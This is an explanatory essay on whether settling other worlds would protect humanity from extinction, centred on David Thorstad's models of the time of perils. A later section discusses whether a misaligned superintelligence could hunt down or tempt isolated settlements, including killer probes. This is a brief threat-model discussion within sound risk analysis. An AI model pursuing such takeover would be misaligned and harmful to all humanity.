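# Space settlement as protection against human extinction, and David Thorstad's critique

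## The argument that settling space would make humanity safe

Space settlement means founding permanent human communities beyond Earth, whether on Mars or the Moon, in artificial habitats, or perhaps one day around other stars. People have wanted it for science, profit, national pride and adventure, and also for safety. Apart from a few astronauts, everyone lives on one planet, so a single large enough catastrophe could kill everybody. If people lived on many worlds, and each could keep going without the others, humanity would die out only if all of them failed.

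Settling several worlds would make human extinction much less likely if the worlds' fates were independent, meaning that a disaster on one made a disaster on another no more likely. If each world had a one in ten chance of losing its whole population in a given century, the chance of three worlds all failing in the same century would be one in a thousand, and for ten worlds it would be one in ten billion. No single world would be any safer, but survivors could resettle the dead ones. The benefit is limited if there could also be a *common-cause catastrophe*, one event or process that destroys all the settlements together. If that has a 1% chance of happening each century, the risk to humanity never drops below 1% a century, however many worlds are settled. Much of the disagreement about settlement and survival is about how large this shared risk is.

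*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Longtermism* is the view that the best things we can do now are best mainly because of their effects on the far future. A thought experiment that Derek Parfit published in 1984 shows why longtermists care so much about extinction. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and judged the second to be many times worse. The deaths of the last 1% would also prevent every later generation from existing and making art, science and philosophy.

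Longtermists therefore hope for *existential security*, a lasting state in which existential risk is very low. Many also believe that existential risk is high now but, if humanity survives, will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. This is the *time of perils hypothesis*. Settling space is one of the main proposed causes of that fall.

### Sagan's two arguments

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) described the few centuries around our own as extraordinary because a species on Earth had become able to wipe itself out and to travel to other worlds, neither of which had been possible before. The same technology brought both abilities. Sagan's list of self-made dangers includes greenhouse gases, ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. His dates show that such dangers can go unrecognized for decades.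 Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, but by his account nobody understood the global consequences of nuclear war until 1983. He thought it likely that we had yet to notice other dangers of our own making, some perhaps worse.

Sagan then imagined a history that might repeat itself on many planets. Intelligent life discovers science and quickly builds things that can destroy its world. Some civilizations limit what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan next claimed that every surviving civilization has a duty to become spacefaring, for the practical purpose of "staying alive", because in the long run impacts from space endanger every planet. In this passage, self-restraint gets a civilization through the time of perils, while spaceflight protects it from asteroids and comets over a much longer timescale.

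A few pages later Sagan made a stronger claim, that self-sufficient communities on many worlds would leave our species "insulated from catastrophe", including unforeseen ones. A large impact on one world would probably leave the others untouched, and a world that wrecked its ozone layer would serve as a warning to the rest. Different worlds would also develop different values and engineering, and Sagan thought this variety would itself make the species safer. He called settlement a cheap insurance policy that would not even require spacefaring nations to double their space budgets.

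Sagan was less sure about the odds than these passages suggest. He discussed an estimate by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who assumed only that we do not live at a special moment in our species' history and calculated that humanity would last between 12 more years and 8 million more, with 97.5% confidence in each limit. Sagan replied that our moment is special. He thought our short-term prospects were worse than Gott's method implies, but that our long-term prospects were better if we get through the short term. This is the time of perils hypothesis in outline. But Sagan also wrote that he did not know how to predict whether destructive technology would hasten extinction more than spaceflight would delay it.

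### Ćirković and Musk

The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends settlement on a much longer timescale. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković 2019) replies to the philosopher Émile Torres, who fears that settlers would evolve into rival species and fight endless wars. Ćirković argues that Earth's biosphere is a single system, and that a single system is always more fragile than many. Eventually, he argues, something will hit it, whether an asteroid or something more exotic, such as an old neutron star too dim for astronomers to spot in time.

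Ćirković cited a traditional estimate of about one in 100 million per year for an asteroid impact that causes human extinction, and noted that the figure for the largest supervolcanic eruptions is about twice as high. He concluded that without extensive space technology humanity could survive for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable. If the asteroid estimate is correct, that risk alone would leave humanity with less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 million years on Earth, but the risk over a single century would be only one in a million. These figures support the "long-term" in Ćirković's title but give very little reason to settle space soon.

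He conceded that refuges, food stockpiles and DNA banks on Earth could also prolong humanity's life, though he thought space would be a more efficient place for many of them. He also denied that settlement needs a justification in terms of its consequences, arguing that moral theories built on duties, rights or virtues can also approve of spreading life and reason through the universe.

Most people have probably met the argument through Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX. His 2017 paper in the journal *New Space*, *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, grew out of a talk he gave in Mexico in September 2016, as Scientific American's *Elon Musk Publishes Plans for Colonizing Mars* reported. Musk wrote that people can either stay on Earth forever, where some extinction event will eventually come, or become a species with many planets, though he added that he had no "immediate doomsday prophecy".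 *The Economist* called the fear behind this argument "as misplaced as it is striking" in a leader that *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, examines. The magazine objected to treating Earth as expendable. This seems unfair to Musk, since people can insure a house without thinking it expendable. A better complaint would be that "eventually" could mean next century or 50 million years from now, and the case for spending money on Mars today depends heavily on which it is.

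Musk discussed threats to humanity again in an interview with the American magazine *Tablet* in December 2026. Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the interview, lists the threats he named as natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI. He newly proposed storing perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026), a Ukrainian report. Musk fears a new dark age in which people forget how to keep modern technology running, and he gave the fall of Rome as an example. He did not explain how the archives would work. An archive could help survivors rebuild after a collapse, but it would not protect against extinction, the disaster in his 2017 paper. For that, Musk still needs the self-sufficient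 Mars colony that he has long described as insurance.

### A danger-by-danger defence

Christopher Lankhof wrote a more systematic defence, *Security Among The Stars*, as a summer research fellow with the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative in 2022. He took the widely accepted existential risks one at a time and asked how humanity's vulnerability to each would change if people lived on more than one world. He argued that settlement would immediately reduce the danger from supervolcanic eruptions but would not change the danger from rogue AI. Lankhof, who favours settlement, concluded that becoming interplanetary would not be enough by itself.

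Lankhof also argued that the design of settlements matters. A settlement that depends on supplies from Earth could die out after a catastrophe there, even if the catastrophe never reached it. Settlers would also have to stop local disasters from setting off others elsewhere. Lankhof accepted that this resilience costs money, so making a settlement safer also makes it harder to keep economically viable. He hoped settlement might help indirectly too, because technology for living on Mars could improve disaster shelters on Earth, and the sight of Earth from space could make people more careful with it. He expected curiosity, profit and national rivalry to drive settlement, with safety playing little part, so he advised influencing the projects early.

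Under his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, a reader named Ryan guessed that very good shelters on Earth would be far cheaper than space colonies and offer most of the same benefits. He also thought self-sustaining colonies unlikely within 60 years unless some other radical technology, such as superhuman AI, came first. Another commenter replied that shelters on Earth are too easy to compromise, because one sleepy resident who orders a pizza or leaves a vent open could let in a pathogen, and nobody might find out until it was too late. In a Mars colony, the commenter argued, carelessness has immediate consequences. The same commenter thought a colony could start to serve as a backup by 2050 to 2060, before it was fully self-sufficient, if it could outlast the catastrophe and then send a few groups back to repopulate Earth. Neither gave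 a calculation, so these are best read as informed guesses. But the point about partial self-sufficiency is a good one, because a colony could be useful against a pandemic well before it could survive alone indefinitely.

### What longtermists need settlement to do

People who make the safety argument tend to run three claims together:

- Settlement would lower some existential risks.
- Settlement would lower total existential risk to almost nothing.
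- Settlement would do this soon, within a few centuries at most.

Few people dispute that settlement would lower some risks, and that may be enough for an ordinary advocate of a Mars base. But longtermists who think existential risk is high need settlement to reduce it very greatly and soon. They argue that preventing extinction this century is enormously valuable because it makes an enormously long future possible, and that argument holds only if such a future is likely enough to count. If the risk is 20% a century and settlement removes only a small part of it, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting another 20 centuries, so preventing extinction now mostly gives it a short reprieve. If settlement would instead remove nearly all the risk, but only after several thousand years, humanity will probably die out first.

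None of the writers above really argues for that combination. Sagan comes closest to saying that settlement would make us safe from almost everything, but he expected that just reaching the moons of the outer planets would take many generations. Ćirković argues about cosmic timescales, Musk gives no date for the extinction event he warns of, and Lankhof denies that settlement alone would be enough.

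### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad bases his critique on this gap. He argues that settlement would come too late, and protect too little against the gravest risks, to support the time of perils hypothesis. Without that hypothesis, he says, two popular views are hard to reconcile. One is *existential risk pessimism*, the view that existential risk this century is very high (20% in his examples). The other is the *astronomical value thesis*, the claim that the best ways available today to reduce existential risk have astronomical value.

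Thorstad first made the case in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He also posted a version on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the people he was criticising would read it. The revised paper, *High risk, low reward*, appeared in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023. Thorstad has written a series about it on his blog, Reflective Altruism, and a short summary, also titled *High Risk, Low Reward*, for an Oxford ethics blog.

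Thorstad's verdict on the time of perils hypothesis shifted a little. The working paper's abstract calls the hypothesis "probably false". The revised paper says that it is not well supported and that the arguments for it, including settlement, are inconclusive, while the blog summary calls it unlikely to be true. The wording matters because even a modest probability that the hypothesis is true could greatly affect longtermists' reasoning.

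Thorstad accepts that reasoning for the sake of argument, including the two theories behind it. In expected value theory, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Under total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, so each additional happy person in the far future makes the world better. Other critics of longtermism attack one or both theories. Thorstad grants them because he wants to persuade the pessimist "on her own turf". A longtermist therefore can't answer him just by pointing out how many people might live in the future. His models count only extinction and leave aside other ways humanity could lose its potential. Ćirković, who does not rest his case on expected value, could accept most of the critique and still want to settle Mars.

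## Why the danger would have to end soon and fall very low

Thorstad's case rests on a few lines of algebra, and he and his critics mostly disagree about the inputs. *High risk, low reward* begins with a model from the philosopher Toby Ord, which Thorstad calls the Simple Model. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that the risk of extinction, r, is the same in every century, and that nothing of value happens after extinction.

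### The Simple Model

Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving this century and the next, and so on. Multiplying the value of each century by the chance of surviving it, and adding up, gives the expected value of the future:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one, if the risk is 20% a century, and 999v if the risk is 0.1%.

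Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the risk this century falls from 20% to 18%. In general, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it secures this century's v plus everything expected afterwards, v(1 − r)/r, and those add up to v/r. So the cut is worth

fr × v/r = fv

and r has dropped out. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.02%. The pessimist has more risk to remove, but there is less future to gain by removing it, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v.

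If v stands for the lives of ten billion people, a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth a billion lives, which would justify a lot of spending. But longtermists often want to claim that even minute reductions in risk matter more than almost anything we could do for people alive today. On the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its level is worth about a hundredth of one life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

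The pessimist's case is even weaker if the cut is measured in percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01v/r, which is 0.5v if the risk is 2% but only 0.05v if it is 20%. Assuming that we can lower the risk in every future century does not help much either. If the risk starts at 20%, a 10% cut in all centuries is worth five-ninths of v, and a 90% cut is worth 45v.

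### Growth does not rescue the pessimist

Future centuries could be far more valuable than this one, especially if people spread through space, so Thorstad also considers cases in which value grows over time. The tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as the present one under linear growth, 100 times as much under quadratic growth, and 1,000 times as much under cubic growth. Cubic growth is the natural choice for space settlement because, if settlers travel outwards in all directions at a fixed speed, the volume of space they occupy grows with the cube of time.

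A 10% cut in this century's risk then has these values:

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth raises every figure, but it raises the optimist's far more than the pessimist's. Under cubic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% should value the cut over a million times as highly as someone who puts it at 20%, because most of the value lies far in the future and the pessimist doesn't expect humanity to survive that long.

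Even the pessimist's 60.5v is a high estimate, because it assumes that the expansion begins now. If value stayed flat for 20 centuries before growing cubically, the same cut in risk would be worth about 0.8v. Thorstad also doubts that growth would be cubic, because demographers' best models project a shrinking population and settlers would have to keep setting out in every direction for many centuries.

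Only exponential growth would fully save the pessimist's argument. With a risk of 20% a century, value only has to grow by 25% a century, or about 0.2% a year, for the sum to become infinite. Thorstad answers that no economist expects exponential growth to last indefinitely. He calculates that income per person, growing at 2.1% a year from $12,000, would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. This seems a sound objection to endless growth, but a long period of exponential growth could still make future centuries enormously more valuable than ours.

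### A short period of danger

The remaining option is to let the risk fall. In Thorstad's time of perils model, humanity faces the high risk r for N centuries, the *perilous period*. If it survives, the risk drops to a much lower level, r_l, the *post-peril risk*, and stays there. A safe future is worth V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l, by the same sum as before. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

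fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe

The first part is the value gained during the perilous period. It can never exceed fv, so any astronomical value has to come from the second part. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, fr, times the chance of surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future that follows.

For a risk of 20% and a cut of 10%, the results are:

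| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The text of *High risk, low reward* pairs the figure of 160 with a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but Thorstad's own table and formula give 160v for 0.01%.)

Thorstad accepts that 160v, with some growth in value added, could well become astronomical. Settlement could therefore give longtermists the value they need, but only if it eliminated almost all the risk, and did so quickly. If a common-cause catastrophe kept the risk at 1% a century however many worlds people settled, cutting today's risk by 10% would be worth only 1.6v, even if the settlements were ready in 200 years. If settlement lowered the risk to 0.01% a century but took 2,000 years, the same cut would be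 worth 3v.

Making the safe period ten times safer multiplies its value by about ten. But if the risk before then is 20% a century, ten more centuries of danger divide the chance of reaching the safe period by a little over nine. An extra thousand-year delay therefore cancels nearly all the benefit of a tenfold improvement in safety.

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect long and happy lives if they survive that period. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should take great care. The second has almost no chance, whatever precautions they take today, and might as well enjoy the time left.

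The formula also limits Thorstad's claim that pessimism counts against the value of reducing risk. For a given N, the factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r = 1/N. If the danger will last five centuries, a cut of a given percentage is worth most to someone who puts the risk at exactly 20%. If it will last two, the value keeps rising until the risk reaches 50%, and someone who believes in a 20% risk should value the cut about eight times as highly as someone who believes in 2%. With a perilous period of 20 centuries the order reverses, and the pessimist should value the cut less than a quarter as highly. So pessimism only becomes a handicap if the danger lasts too long. (This applies to cuts of a given percentage of the risk. A cut of one percentage point never becomes more valuable as the risk rises.)

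### Is constant risk the right assumption?

A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper objected that its conclusion depends mostly on assuming constant risk, even in the safe period. A hundred people are easier to wipe out than a million, so a growing population should become safer, especially if its parts survive or perish independently. The commenter also found it absurd that a risk of 0.01% a century, which Thorstad treats as very low, would give humanity practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. But the commenter conceded that some risks grow with population. More people means more danger if a single person who wants to destroy everything can do it.

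Thorstad replied that the risk could fall, but that the fall needs an explanation. He wrote that in most models, humanity has no chance of surviving forever unless the risk keeps falling without end, at something like an exponential or faster pace and with a high enough rate of decline. He asked the commenter to write down a model with a mechanism that would produce such a decline.

The request is fair, but the mathematical condition is too strict. It would be enough for the risk in the Nth century to fall in proportion to 1/N², which is much slower than exponential decline. An even slower decline is enough to make the expected future enormous. If the risk in the Nth century is about 1/N, the expected length of the future is infinite. A reader commenting on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), a forum post by Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends longtermism, set out to argue against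 him but changed sides on realising this. A 1/N decline isn't far-fetched, since a civilization that has lasted N centuries has some evidence that its risk per century is not much higher than 1/N.

Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on. Humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries is then almost 4%, compared with about one in five billion if the risk stays at 20%. But the infinite total builds up extremely slowly. If we count only the next 100 million years, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 1.2v if every century has the same value, and about 100,000v if value grows linearly. So the commenter was right that the assumption of constant risk matters a great deal, but if risk declines this gently, value must also grow for the cut to be worth an astronomical amount. Settlement might both lower the risk and make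 value grow, provided that the new worlds do not all share the same dangers.

### Is a small chance of safety enough?

Another objection keeps the model but concerns how sure we have to be that the danger will end. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to another of Thorstad's papers, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes that there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and, if it is, only a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first. Preventing extinction would then be 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. Some longtermists think the future could hold 10^52 people, and dividing a number that large by 100 hardly matters. The blogger adds that even a civilization doomed to die after 10,000 years might create immense value first, for instance by running huge numbers of happy digital minds.

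Chappell made the general point two months earlier. If we give just 1% credence to a model on which the stakes are extremely high, the stakes are high in expectation whatever the other 99% implies, unless we have to give similar weight to an equally extreme outcome in the opposite direction. On this view, Thorstad has to show that the probability of the time of perils hypothesis is vanishingly small, not just low.

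If we give 1% credence to the danger ending, the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how low the risk would then fall. Take a risk of 20% a century, a 10% cut and a perilous period of two centuries. Suppose we give 1% credence to the risk then falling to 0.01% a century, and 99% to its staying at 20% forever. The cut is worth 0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v, which is 17 times the Simple Model's figure but not astronomical. If we instead give the 1% credence to the risk falling to one in a billion a century, the cut is worth about 160,000v. That hypothesis is much bolder, because it requires humanity to become practically immune even to asteroids, which on the traditional estimate pose a risk of one in a million a century.

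In a 2022 reply under his forum post, Thorstad had already conceded that, on many assumptions, reducing risk has astronomical value even if there is only a one in a million chance that a strong version of the hypothesis is true, with a very short perilous period and very low risk afterwards. But he made four points in response.

Thorstad wants to weaken the case for longtermism gradually, by what he calls "shedding zeroes". If someone thinks the best longtermist projects are 10^15 times better than the alternatives, a credence of one in 100,000 in the time of perils removes five of the fifteen zeroes. Doubts about moral theory, or about whether the future will be good, may remove more. Thorstad thought uncertainty about the time of perils might remove between three and ten zeroes, which would leave the case for longtermism more vulnerable to the other doubts.

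He also argued that it matters whether risk stays low once it falls. Risk might fall within 200 years and then rise again from time to time, because people will go on inventing destructive technologies and choosing reckless leaders. If the post-peril risk is 0.01% a century but returns to 20% in one century out of every hundred, the safe future's value drops from about 10,000v to under 500v, and the 160v in the table becomes roughly 8v.

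Thorstad adds that someone who needs only a small probability that the danger will soon fall and stay very low still has to argue for it. Without an argument, he thinks the probability should start out very low, perhaps below one in a billion, because few quantities in nature rise sharply, soon drop to almost nothing and then stay there forever.

Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) develops this into a complaint about how longtermists argue. The "gambit" is to leave his doubts about a claim unanswered, give the claim a modest probability anyway, and observe that a modest probability is enough for the argument. Thorstad objects that anyone can invent high-stakes scenarios this way. His example is the "time of carols", in which somebody ties up everyone in the future and forces them to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability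 below 10^−100. Since at most one of countless competing scenarios can come true, most must have tiny probabilities.

Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis combines several bold claims: that risk is now 10% to 20% a century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give the combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10^−15. He adds that longtermists also rely on giving some probability to favorable views about moral theory and about how seriously to take tiny probabilities, and that each such step lowers the expected value by more orders of magnitude.

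Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works and had used 1% only as an illustration. He also said the carols scenario is far less credible than the time of perils. Thorstad answered that his papers state no probability for the hypothesis because he has not given adequate grounds for one. He calls the arguments "inconclusive" so that readers can judge how weak they are.

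Chappell has the stronger logical point. "Inconclusive" arguments, or even a hypothesis that is "probably false", do not threaten the astronomical value thesis unless the probability is also tiny, and Thorstad's papers do not establish that. The comparison with carols doesn't establish it either, because nobody is working towards endless carols, while, as another commenter pointed out, people generally want to avoid dying in disasters and can be expected to keep trying. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the same forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years. Still, most of the value comes from the strongest versions of the hypothesis, in which safety is almost perfect and lasts almost forever. It is easy to accept a 1% chance that risk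 will fall somewhat, but that does not justify giving these strongest versions a 1% chance.

Thorstad thinks those who hope that growing wisdom will make us safe, such as Sagan and Ord, have not explained how it could cut risk so far and so fast. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of dangers that pessimists attribute to technology, and that it assumes societies divide their resources optimally.

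Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, made a broader case in a 2022 comment reproduced on the EA Forum's *Time of perils* page. He thinks it quite likely that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, and he gives seven reasons. Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization will stop biological threats, and neutral countries will be able to withstand a nuclear winter. Local production will make economies easier to rebuild, space settlement will protect against local disruption, well-behaved AI will block dangerous AI, and advanced technology will make good policies last. Shulman gives each reason only a sentence, which is too little to prove the case, but he does identify ways the risk could fall. His case also depends much less on settlement than Sagan's did, since protection against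 local disruption is only one of the seven reasons.

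## Which risks distance would reduce, and how soon

Settlement protects people against disasters that stay on one world, so its value depends on how many of the serious ones would stay there. Suppose there are k settlements, counting Earth, and each has a probability p of dying out in a given century, independently of the others. Suppose also that a common-cause catastrophe has a probability q of destroying them all. The probability that humanity dies out that century is then

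q + (1 − q)p^k

The second term is the chance that no common-cause catastrophe happens but every settlement fails separately anyway. If p is 10%, the risk to humanity is:

| Common-cause risk (q) | 1 settlement | 2 settlements | 3 settlements | 5 settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 19% | 10.9% | 10.1% | 10% |

With no common-cause risk, five settlements are ten thousand times safer than one. If the common-cause risk, q, is 10%, five are less than twice as safe as one, and nearly all the improvement comes from adding the second settlement.

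Many disasters fall in between, because they might or might not spread from world to world. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of destroying Earth and, if it does, a separate 50% chance of reaching each of four other settlements. The chance of losing all five is about 0.6%. If the 50% chance rises to 99%, the chance of losing all five is 9.6%, and it would take about 460 other settlements to make humanity a hundred times safer than it would be on Earth alone.

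### What settlement would leave in place

Thorstad divides existential risks into natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and anthropogenic ones, which come from human activity. In *High risk, low reward* he agrees that settlement could greatly reduce the natural risks, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer giant impacts or eruptions in quick succession. But these make up very little of what worries pessimists. He cites estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives these chances of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years:

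| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
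| Total | 1 in 6 |

AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) covers the figures for nuclear war and climate change. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris interviewed Ord about pandemics and AI in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020). The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning to readers that the numbers show only the right order of magnitude.

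If settlement removed every natural, nuclear and environmental risk in the table, including natural pandemics, total risk would fall by about a third of a percentage point, from 16.7% to just over 16.3%. On the Simple Model, humanity's expected future would grow from 5 centuries to about 5.1. Ord's caveat makes little difference. If his figures for these risks were ten times too low, settlement would remove about three percentage points and leave the other 16. To bring the risk down to 0.01% a century, settlement would also have to prevent more than 99.9% of the remaining risk.

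A commenter under Thorstad's forum post argued that such estimates understate what settlement could do. A nuclear war that killed nobody on Mars might still end industrial civilization on Earth, and the commenter thought survivors might not rebuild it. If the chance of such a collapse this century were 20%, and one collapse in ten proved permanent, the existential risk would be 2%. That is about six times what Ord assigns to all the natural, nuclear and environmental risks together, but still small beside the 16% that remains. (Ord's figures already include permanent collapse, so a 2% risk would mean they are too low.) Thorstad agreed that settlements would help a great deal with catastrophes short of extinction, and thought there was a good chance that COVID would never have reached Mars.

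Most of that 16% comes from AI, engineered pandemics and dangers not yet identified. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take control of all life on Earth but not deal with "a few stubborn Martian colonists". He finds it equally hard to believe that scientists could kill everyone on Earth with a designed pathogen but fail to get it to another planet. He accepts that either could happen, but thinks both are far too unlikely to produce the enormous fall in risk that pessimists need.

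His argument is weaker for pandemics than for AI. Another forum commenter pointed out that a laboratory accident could start an engineered pandemic, and settlement would probably protect humanity against that. If people on Earth were visibly dying, a Mars colony could close its airlocks. Thorstad replied to a similar point that the pessimist has stranger scenarios in mind, such as a sleeper virus that infects everyone on Earth before its makers activate it. People who could do that might also be able to infect a few travellers to Mars. The commenter answered that more settlements would give people more time to find the virus before it became active. This seems right, and a distant colony might well survive most engineered pandemics. But even if settlement removed that risk entirely, Ord's figures would still leave a total risk of about 13%.

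### Could some settlements hide?

Ord doubts that settlement would make humanity safe. He argues in *The Precipice* that disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are correlated across planets, so if one of these happens on one planet, it is somewhat more likely to happen on others. He considers misaligned AI and vacuum collapse almost completely correlated. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical event in which space falls into a lower-energy state and destruction spreads outward at the speed of light. Ord still thinks settlement would help, because it would deal with the uncorrelated risks.

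Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, accepts this for vacuum collapse but not for AI. A misaligned AI that spreads as information needs someone to receive it. Most settlements would probably stay in touch with one another, but some people would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact. Rendall admits that a ban on contact would be hard to enforce. Even totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tempting people to listen. But some settlements might have their own superintelligent AI to help block the signals, and others might give up modern technology altogether. Only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

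He also thinks distance favours defenders. An attack would have to cross an enormous distance in view of its target, and the attacker would need strange motives to bother with isolated settlers in the outer solar system. He suggests that even ten settlements within the solar system would give a reasonable chance that some would successfully cut themselves off.

The replies under *Space settlement and the time of perils* are mostly about how fragile those ten settlements would be. One commenter argued that an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably also kill everyone on other planets, where survival is much harder. Distance would offer little protection, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. The AI would not need anyone there to receive a signal, because it could send an automated killer probe far more easily than people could send a shipload of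 settlers. The commenter also asked why an AI would kill the isolated Sentinelese islanders on Earth. If it would do so to use all available matter for computing, it would have the same reason to go to Pluto.

Another commenter doubted that people could live on another planet without technology at least as good as ours. This seems to rule out settlers surviving by renouncing technology, at least in our solar system, since people on Mars, for example, would need technology to breathe. A third commenter answered that living off Earth gives people a strong incentive to develop whatever self-sufficiency requires. That may be true, but those people would have to keep the technology.

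Rendall's argument is strongest if each settlement's chance of escape is independent of the others'. If ten settlements each have an independent 20% chance of hiding from a hostile AI, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. But much of the uncertainty is about the AI itself, and all the settlements face the same AI. If there is a 50% chance that it is both able and determined to find everyone, humanity's chance of survival can't exceed 50%, however many settlements there are. Reducing Ord's estimated 10% risk from AI to 0.01% would require hiding to work 99.9% of the time. Rendall gives good reasons to think that a few hermits might survive, but those reasons fall far short of supporting a 99.9% success rate.

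### Could settlement make things worse?

Some critics think spreading out would create new dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects war. Rendall quotes his warning that the settled solar system would be like "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs", and that beam weapons might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles cross the Earth. Rendall replies that bombs don't matter if nobody can deliver them, and matter less if delivery takes long enough for the target to prepare. He adds that distance removes reasons to fight as well as opportunities. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, presumably because they hardly deal with each other. Rendall was unsure about beam weapons, but a commenter cited an estimate that lasers are effective against anything able to react only out to about one light second, which is less than the distance to the Moon.

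Torres fears endless wars between rival species of settlers, and argues that without a common government they would live in permanent fear of one another even when they were not fighting. Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supply and concentrating their forces. He argues that plunder would make no sense, because defenders could destroy whatever the attackers wanted and there would be billions of undefended stars elsewhere. He also argues that humanity will diversify even if everyone stays on Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach.

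This answer is convincing for wars between stars, but less so for the next few centuries. Ćirković regards the solar system's signal delays of minutes or hours as trivial. He therefore doubts that Martians would drift into a separate species, but such short delays also mean that Deudney's planets would be close enough for conflict. Ćirković makes two concessions that also matter for AI. The defenders in his argument lose their advantage if the attackers have vastly better technology, which he thinks unlikely between human factions but which is what people fear from a superintelligence. He also says that dangerous ideas would spread more easily by radio signals and self-reproducing software than by conquest, a channel that worries Ord too. Ćirković trusts that defences against such things will improve, as they have against computer viruses.

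A more exotic risk is an accident or weapon that could destroy a whole galaxy. A forum post, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, quotes Ord's observation that settling more star systems creates more opportunities for such a disaster. If people settled 100 billion systems, and each could set off something like vacuum collapse, humanity would face as much of that risk in one century as a single system would pose in 100 billion centuries. To keep the total below 0.01% a century, the risk from each system would have to be below one in 10^15 a century.

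So the q in the formula above may rise with the number of settlements. Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance per century of dying out on its own and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone. Adding settlements then lowers the risk of extinction until there are six, when it is about 0.0007% per century, and raises it after that. With a million settlements, there is a 63% chance that at least one would destroy everyone within a century. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Ord's view that security rises as people spread out and later falls.

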